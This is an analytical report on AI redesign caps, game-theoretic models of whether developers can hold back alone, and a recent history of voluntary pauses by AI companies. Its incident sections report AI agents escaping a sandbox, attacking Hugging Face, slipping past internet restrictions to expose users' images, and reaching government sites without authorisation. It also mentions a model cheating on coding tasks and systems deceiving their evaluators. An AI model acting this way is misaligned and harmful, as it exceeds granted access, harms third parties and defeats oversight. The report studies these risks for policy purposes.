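| Narrow retraining | Train the model on examples of false readings | New variations may still work, and other behaviour may change |

The owner should usually try the software repair first, because it leaves the model's values unchanged and is easy to reverse. Access limits are especially useful against flaws nobody has found yet, because they reduce the harm an attacker can do even when nobody else knows how the attack works. Retraining is harder to check and brings back some of the risk the cap was meant to avoid.

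A newer AI model could help with monitoring, but it might have the kind of altered values that worried the owner. The owner could let it raise alarms or stop risky actions, but not give orders. It could still do harm by blocking a necessary action, so staff would need a way to overrule it.

None of these repairs will help much if the model is generally too easy to deceive. Training it on a hundred known deceptions might leave thousands of others that work. A filter cannot make up for reasoning much weaker than the attacker's, because an old system may approve a plan whose dangers only a better one would notice. The owner would then have to reduce the system's powers, perhaps until it only gave advice and engineers operated the switches themselves. If that is too slow or expensive, the owner must either accept the danger or redesign the system.

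### How a security exception can swallow the cap

A cap on redesigns needs an exception for security fixes, but the exception tends to grow because almost any improvement can make a system harder to attack. In the first year, for example, the grid's owner patches one flaw. Two years later, it asks to retrain the model against a class of attacks. It then argues that the model's weak reasoning is itself a security flaw. A year after that, it asks for a complete redesign, saying that attackers now have AI that only a new system can resist. The owner may sincerely believe that each change is needed for security.

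The same thing can happen through the amount of security training. If this training used 1.2% of the original training compute in the first year and doubled every year as attacks became more common, the total would pass a third of the original compute during the fifth year, even if every patch responded to a real attack.

A workable exception would therefore start with evidence of a particular flaw. The owner would show an independent tester how to reproduce the flaw and explain why changing software or access would not be enough. A general claim that attackers are improving would not qualify, because it will be true every year. After the repair, the tester would check that the flaw was gone and compare the system's other behaviour and abilities with the stored original. A patch that also made the system much better at unrelated work would have to be narrowed.

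The owner may need to keep a flaw secret until it finishes the repair. Carlini and colleagues handle a similar problem by publishing a hash of each secret report and promising to reveal the report within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainers. The grid's owner could give the enforcer a hash of its evidence on the day it found the flaw, and the full evidence later. This would prove that the owner had not invented the justification afterwards.

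To respond quickly to threats, the owner could change software and tighten access immediately, then report these changes within a day. Retraining would wait for a quick review, and tighter access limits would protect the system in the meantime. If the danger was too urgent to wait for the review, the owner could install a temporary patch that expired after, for example, 30 days unless the tester approved it.

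The exception also needs a fixed limit, much as the naval treaty of 1922 let navies add only a limited weight of protection to old battleships. The limit could be the part of the training allowance reserved for patches, which would give the owner a reason to save retraining for flaws it couldn't fix in other ways.

The cap should still allow for a flaw so serious that only a redesign will fix it, but without adding an extra redesign. For instance, an owner limited to one redesign every ten years could bring the year-ten redesign forward to year six, then wait until year 20 for the next. The total number of redesigns would stay the same, but the successor would have to last 14 years. The owner would therefore have good reason to check first whether reducing the old system's powers until year ten would be enough.

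## Whether one developer or country can hold back alone

An owner that keeps to a cap while its rivals redesign freely falls further behind them in ability and has to do extra security work. How long it accepts this depends partly on what it expects those rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when holding back alone makes sense.

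### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, have each promised to keep a redesign cap. Each must decide whether to keep its cap without knowing what the other will do. Eventually one of them will build a system powerful enough to settle the contest between them. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of building that system first. If only one breaks its cap, its chance rises to 80%. But if the winner broke its cap, there is a 10% chance that people lose control of the new system. Losing control would harm A and B equally.

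A safe win is worth 100 points. In the first case, the loser gets nothing and a loss of control takes 100 points from each side. A developer that breaks its cap alone can then expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100) = 64 points. The next table gives the other results and three variations. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whose fuller model comes next.

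| Assumptions | Both keep | Break alone | Keep alone | Both break | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, loss of control costs 100 | 50 | 64 | 12 | 35 | Break, whatever the other does |
| Loser gets half, loss of control costs 100 | 75 | 74 | 48 | 57.5 | Do what the other does |
| Loser gets nothing, loss of control costs 500 | 50 | 32 | −20 | −5 | Do what the other does |
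| Loser gets nothing, loss of control costs 1,500 | 50 | −48 | −100 | −105 | Keep, whatever the other does |

With the original numbers, A does better by breaking its cap whatever B does. If B keeps its cap, A gets 64 points instead of 50, and if B breaks its cap, A gets 35 instead of 12. B is in the same position, so both break their caps and get 35 points each, although both would have had 50 if they had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

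When the loser gets half the prize, or the penalty for a loss of control is 500, each side does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to keep its cap. With a penalty of 500, A should keep its cap if it thinks B is at least 45% likely to do the same. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold falls to 8%.

Let W be the fraction of the prize that the loser misses, and K the cost of a loss of control. Breaking the cap pays against a rival that keeps its own when

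K < 375W − 100

and against a rival that breaks when

K < 1,350W − 100

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a developer whose rival keeps its cap will keep its own if it thinks a loss of control is at least 2.75 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival breaks its cap, the threshold rises to 12.5 times, because restraint achieves less when the rival is already taking the risk. A can only lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 8% by keeping its cap when B breaks its own.

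### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model two states that compete to build superintelligence. Each state either races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for as long as maximum safety requires. If both choose the same, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

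The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest with σ at 0.1. For each state, it shows how great the harm from a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for that state to hold back.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Leader holds back even if its rival races | Rival holds back if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 8.9 | 1.6 |
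| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% | Any cost | 3.9 |

A lead makes it much easier to hold back alone. A state with a 95% chance of winning has little to gain from racing, and a catastrophe would destroy a prize it was almost sure to get. But the same lead gives the rival more reason to race. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, it is rational for the leader to pause even though the rival races. The leader still wins about 62% of the time after pausing, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

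Smaller prizes and greater uncertainty also favour restraint. For two equal states, the figure of 8.9 falls to 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, and to 2.2 if the prize is unchanged but σ doubles. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one state always wins in their formulas, so a larger σ means that leads and haste have less effect on which state wins.

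The preprint, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. It takes the 15% risk from surveys of researchers, which vary widely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. This is good evidence of public concern, but weaker evidence of whether leaders would give up an advantage over a rival, which is what K measures.

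### More rivals and more information

Real developers have several competitors and know something about how far each has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how these two facts affect the risk of disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

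Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety each team chooses when no team can gain by changing its choice alone. The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1), when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
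|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut many corners, and a winner that has beaten four others is less likely to be weak.

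Information about capability is dangerous because the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is. In the model, when every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, compared with 40% if enmity fell to 0.5. Today's developers are closer to this case than to complete ignorance because benchmark scores are public, although they can still hide their internal models.

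The teams in this model race once, for a single prize, and cannot make agreements. The table also assumes maximum enmity, which means each team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. At lower enmity, the teams would consider a disaster worse than losing, as the two developers in the first game do, and would take fewer risks.

### Why repeated play depends on early detection

If developers compete year after year, each can punish the other for breaking a promise. Suppose the points in the first row of the first table are yearly profits, and a loss of control is a costly accident that both companies survive. Each year, there is an 80% chance that the contest continues for another year. Suppose B keeps its cap until it notices that A has broken its own, and then breaks its cap for good. B's threat is believable because once A has broken its cap, B gets 35 points a year by breaking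 its own and only 12 by keeping it.

If A keeps its cap throughout, it can expect 250 points in total. If A breaks it and B notices after one year, A can expect 204. The total rises to 227 if B takes two years to notice, 246 if it takes three and 261 if it takes four. In this example, A gains from breaking the cap only if B takes at least four years to notice.

B has much less time to notice a breach if the contest is likely to end soon. If the contest has a 50% chance of continuing for another year, A expects 100 points from keeping its cap, 99 from a breach that B notices after one year, and 114 from one that B notices after two. If A could win before B noticed the breach, B would have no later round in which to punish it, and its threat would not deter A. This is the main difficulty with relying on repeated play for frontier AI, where one side may expect a single breakthrough to be decisive.

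Whether rivals can detect a violation also depends on the form of the cap, since they can see an early release but not a broken waiting period. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people assess its capabilities imprecisely.

A mistaken accusation could also end a cap that both sides were keeping. B could limit the damage by retaliating for a fixed time and then returning to its cap. In the example with an 80% chance of continuing, A gains an extra 14 points from a breach that B notices after a year. A would lose 12 points from one year of retaliation, which is too little to deter the breach, and 21.6 points from two years, which is enough.

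Repeated play therefore requires some of the information that makes a single race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An outside inspector could reduce this conflict by confirming that each developer is keeping to its cap without revealing how capable its models are.

### What happens to a lineage that stops redesigning itself

The games described so far either end with a winner or continue between the same two developers. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a population of AI systems over many generations. Each system designs successors, and people decide how much computing power to give those successors. Harris calls the ratio of the successors' total computing power to the original system's its fitness, so a system with a fitness of 1.1 passes on 1.1 times as much computing power as it had.

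A lineage is a system and everything descended from it. Its long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its total computing power grows in each generation. If Z(s) is the total after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of

Z(s)^(1/s)

as s increases. For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 1.44 has an exponent of 1.2, because two generations together multiply its computing power by 1.44. Harris proves that if a lineage's exponent stays below that of the whole population, its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

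The strictest possible redesign cap allows a system to produce only copies of itself. Harris calls such a system a locked copy. Its fitness never changes, so its exponent equals its fitness. Suppose a locked lineage with a fitness of 1 starts with half of all computing power, and a lineage that keeps redesigning, with an exponent of 1.1, starts with the other half. The locked lineage's share falls to 28% after ten generations and below 1% after fifty.

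The locked lineage keeps all its computing power in this example, and its share falls only because the other lineage grows. This may not matter to a ministry that wants a system to run a power grid, but it will matter to an army that has to match a rival's strength.

The result changes if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, in which case Harris proves that locked copies take over. Suppose all systems have reached the limit and 1% of each unlocked system's successors are locked. Locked systems never produce unlocked ones, so the unlocked share falls to about 37% after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. But the locked copies that take over have a fitness close to the maximum. A lineage that locks itself early, at a much lower fitness, still dwindles.

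If fitness can rise without limit, new designs will eventually outgrow any locked copy, however good it was when its owner locked it. This supports waiting until progress levels off before making a system permanent.

It is a strong assumption that every system in the population has a guaranteed chance of a locked copy, and one owner's cap does not make it true. Harris also assumes that the systems do not communicate or adapt to one another, or to what people do. Systems with high fitness also need not have good values. If systems gain computing power by deceiving their evaluators, selection favours deception as well as ability, and the surviving systems may be locked with both traits.

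### The dispute over whether racing is rational

People who think restraint is futile usually expect powerful AI soon, believe that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, and expect a rival to pursue it whatever they do. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that America would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after prominent researchers called for a ban.

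Some advocates of racing also think it could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to work on safety at the critical moment. Another argument is that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

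Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, where only the order of the numbers matters, and revise them in three steps.

| Payoffs to one side | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
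| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include losing control of AI, a rival starting a war to stop the leader, and misuse of AI that works as its owner intends. Safety research cannot remove all these dangers, because some require laws and agreements that take time to make. A race also leaves researchers less time to study each model before a more capable one replaces it.

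Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate, because it might need a large lead. Rivals could steal its models, train their own on its models' answers or sabotage its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the system.

These arguments make a good case for mutual restraint, but they don't show that holding back alone is wise. In the last row, a side whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but they note that extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance, which might make holding back the better choice. The increase from 3 to 5 also assumes that cooperation is possible, which people who call restraint futile would dispute.

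Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether rivals will race even if one side holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. They also reply to Aschenbrenner that China might attack before America's lead became decisive, and that an American government might not use the lead to work on safety.

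The evidence about China comes largely from what officials say and do in public, so it can't rule out a hidden programme. Whatever China is doing, a single American company may still find it hard to hold back, because American developers are already competing closely with one another and the models above suggest that restraint is hardest to sustain between closely matched competitors.

### When restraint can last without an agreement

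A large lead most directly helps a developer hold back alone, but stopping uses it up. A developer seven months ahead can stop for seven months before its rival catches up if the rival keeps improving at the same pace, or for three and a half months if the rival can catch up twice as fast by copying. Records on Epoch AI's index have typically lasted about seven weeks, so a leader could probably keep to Anthropic's 14-day wait alone without losing first place. It might lose first place during a wait of 60 to 90 days if its other research did not make up the time. No developer's lead is nearly large enough for it to keep a ten-year cap alone and stay in front.

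A developer's lead lasts longer when its methods spread slowly to rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most determined state thieves. A developer that wants to hold back should therefore improve its security first. However, fast spread also helps restraint in one way, because being first to make a breakthrough is worth less if everyone can soon copy it. A developer holding back is worst off when rivals can easily copy its existing work but cannot copy a decisive advance after one of them makes it.

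An owner can also hold back for longer if losing the race would do it little harm. In the first game, where a loss of control subtracts 100 points, keeping a cap while a rival breaks its own makes sense only if the loser still gets more than about 85% of the winner's payoff. A ministry running a power grid might meet this condition if it can defend the grid, since a better system in another country doesn't stop its own from working. A company does not meet it if all its customers will leave for the best model.

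The rival's fear of the technology also matters. Suppose the winner takes everything, and A puts the harm from a loss of control at 500 points while B puts it at only 100. B will break its cap whatever A does, and A, expecting this, will reluctantly break its own. If B comes to share A's estimate, both can keep their caps as long as each is reasonably confident in the other. A may therefore achieve more by showing B convincing evidence of the danger than by promising to keep its own cap for a long time. A could also begin with a short public cap, to find out whether B will do the same before A has fallen far behind.

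## How voluntary limits at AI companies have fared

The voluntary limits AI companies have tried are far shorter than a ten-year redesign cap. Some were promises to stop if a model became too dangerous, others were pauses after security incidents, and the newest is Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. They are still the most direct evidence of whether closely matched developers can hold back when nobody forces them to.

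### Promises made between 2023 and early 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced such a pause. Because the proposal was for everyone to stop together, it gave no developer a reason to go first. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

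Anthropic made more specific promises that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous ones. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model, so that it would know what to look for next. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully kept its promise to define level 4.

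Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said that its current policy defined the capabilities that would put a model at level 4. That was true, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching level 4, and Obsolete found no detailed version of these. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from the same page to find out.

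*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) supports a more charitable reading of such changes. It compares company safety commitments to the first rough version of a product. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, thought the science of AI risk might take decades to mature, so companies should publish imperfect rules early and keep revising them. He suggested critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they list and eventually settle the open questions. By that standard, revising the policy was reasonable, but leaving the warning-sign tests undefined when the level 3 model came out was not a good sign.

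The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause covers safeguards, not pace, but it resembles a strategy of copying the other developer, so one careless rival can lower the standard for every developer with such a clause.

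At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down but said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries", according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. A month later, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

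The pledge had lasted 29 months. A large lead makes it easier for a company to hold back alone, but the leading developers are usually so close together that a company that makes such a lead a condition for pausing may seldom meet it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down its AI training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

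OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its engineers used the time to secure their research systems and extend their monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said it wanted "to take the time necessary to meet those standards" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

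The large run began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later. OpenAI had announced the pause about two weeks before that release, so the pause did not stop it from releasing a new flagship.

By 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the change of tone followed former researchers' warnings, resignations and news of agents breaking out of sandboxes. Siddiqui also noted that GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training would have freed some of that computing power for customers, reducing the cost of the pause to OpenAI, though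 this doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere.

No joint pause followed, but later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own after new incidents. In one, an agent on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, contrasts this pause with Anthropic's later delay, which no incident had prompted.

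OpenAI reportedly resumed training on 1 October, which would mean the pause lasted less than two weeks. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI still had a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November, so the pause did not keep it out of that month's round of releases.

### Agreement in September, new models in November

In July, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which held that no company could slow down alone and that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) to deal with emerging risks. The signatories could not bind their employers. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than an immediate stop.

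Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had come to believe that investing in safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He described Anthropic as trying to put "prudence over profit" and acknowledged that critics accused it of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it.

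Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to manage the pace of frontier AI and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

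The heads of the AI laboratories publicly agreed that they needed to slow down, but not on how fast to go. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence doesn't delay new models.

Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even this commitment weakened in practice. He praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says the evaluators have not received the full access an employee has. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and complete access proved expensive and inconvenient.

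AI companies kept releasing new models. *Skynet With A Press Office*, a partisan but detailed account from Freedom Bunker, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI defended their continued releases by saying they planned to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it.

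That defence is partly fair, since nobody had promised to stop. Public scores show no sign of a slower pace, though, since Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch AI's trend line. But developers may have begun work on the November models before September, so a real slowdown in training might only become visible in models released in 2027.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic made its announcement in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, after the principles for legislation. The announcement went further than the September commitments because it changed what the company did with its own models.

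The largest measure delays the next model's pre-training by at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January 2027. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (The Straits Times).

Anthropic says it used the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and is reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pre-training data.

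Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. More than 100 others are due to follow, including leaders of capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These transfers would take longer to reverse than the postponed start date, and they may slow the company more, because staff who move can't spend the six weeks preparing a better model.

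The 14-day waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait if it has judged the model safe to use internally.

The wording leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve capabilities. For example, researchers might use a new model in its first week to find out why an older one cheats on programming tasks. This is safety work, but a model that stops cheating may also become a better programmer. Someone outside the research team needs to decide such cases, and an embedded evaluator could do it.

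Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that the releases will stay on hold until the company gets better at detecting misuse. The pause was easier because Fable 5.2 had come out earlier in the month and topped Epoch AI's index. A company loses much less by holding back its next model when its current one is new than when customers are already leaving for a competitor.

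Amodei calls the 14-day waiting period an experiment and "a first small step", and he hopes "to formalize over time" what Anthropic has begun. Diario TI says he presents all the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop the waiting period without breaking a promise. Calling it an experiment is more honest than making a permanent pledge the company might later abandon, but it gives rivals little reason to rely on it.

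### Why 14 days when Amodei recommends 60 to 90

Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, whose investors want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public that month and had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

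The shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November after the news, having dipped below the offering price of $83 the week before. This is only weak evidence that investors will tolerate restraint, because other parts of the essay also moved the market. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it built itself, and that Claude sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

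Anthropic may also have kept the wait short so it could learn how a waiting period works before extending it. Amodei says the number of days may increase. Both reasons may have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. If Anthropic extends the wait after a few models without waiting for its rivals, the learning explanation will look stronger.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months. Six weeks is about a fifth of that lead, but almost as long as a new model typically holds the record.

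The delay looks smaller when measured in capability. The table converts each length of time into points on Epoch AI's index, at 14 points a year. The figures for the company measures are for a delay in which all progress stops, so the real loss should be smaller.

| Limit | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's waiting period, for each model | 14 days | 0.5 |
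| Anthropic's pre-training delay | 42 days or more | 1.6 or more |
| Waiting period Amodei wants in law, for each model | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Two-year redesign cap, by the end | 2 years | 28 |
| Ten-year redesign cap, by the end | 10 years | 140 |

Each of the company measures set its company back by less than the 2.5-point margin of error that Epoch AI gave for Kimi K3, so nobody could confirm from benchmark scores that a company had made the sacrifice. A two-year cap lasts about 17 times as long as the six-week delay, and a ten-year cap about 87 times as long, so a company's success with a short delay is weak evidence that it could keep a long cap.

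### Critics who want more and critics who want less

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. On that assumption, the rule would delay that point by less than three months, even if all progress halted during every wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

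Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent this, whatever its rivals do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Zvi defended it in reply.

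In the two-developer game, anyone who expects human extinction will consider a loss of control bad enough to justify holding back even if the rival doesn't. But one side's restraint lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points, so someone who accepts Häggström's view of the stakes could still think that Anthropic would do more good by staying in the industry and influencing it, if its influence lowered the risk by more than that. The "raise awareness" half of SURA is meant to increase the effect of stopping, since governments would find it hard to ignore a leading developer that shut down its research.

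Amodei bases his case for staying on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

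Zvi accepts that the recruitment effect is real but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, encouraging others to copy them doesn't justify speeding up the race. He points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out in time that it couldn't. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei is continuing mainly because of competition or would want to continue anyway.

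Others in the industry think Amodei is asking for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also fears that leading companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

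These objections are mainly about the proposed law, since a company that delays its own model takes nothing away from Argil. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the second objection by covering only frontier companies, not smaller ones, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to meet rules that the established companies helped shape. He responds to people who would rather trust the companies by arguing that voluntary measures, including Anthropic's, are not enough because one careless developer could endanger the public.

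The charge that the announcement serves Anthropic's interests is difficult to test. The company is known partly for its caution, and Amodei says that reputation attracts staff. But a measure can benefit a company and still reduce risk. It would be more useful to know whether Anthropic would keep to the measure when doing so clearly cost more than it brought in, and none of the November measures has yet lasted long enough to show this.

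### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have improved.

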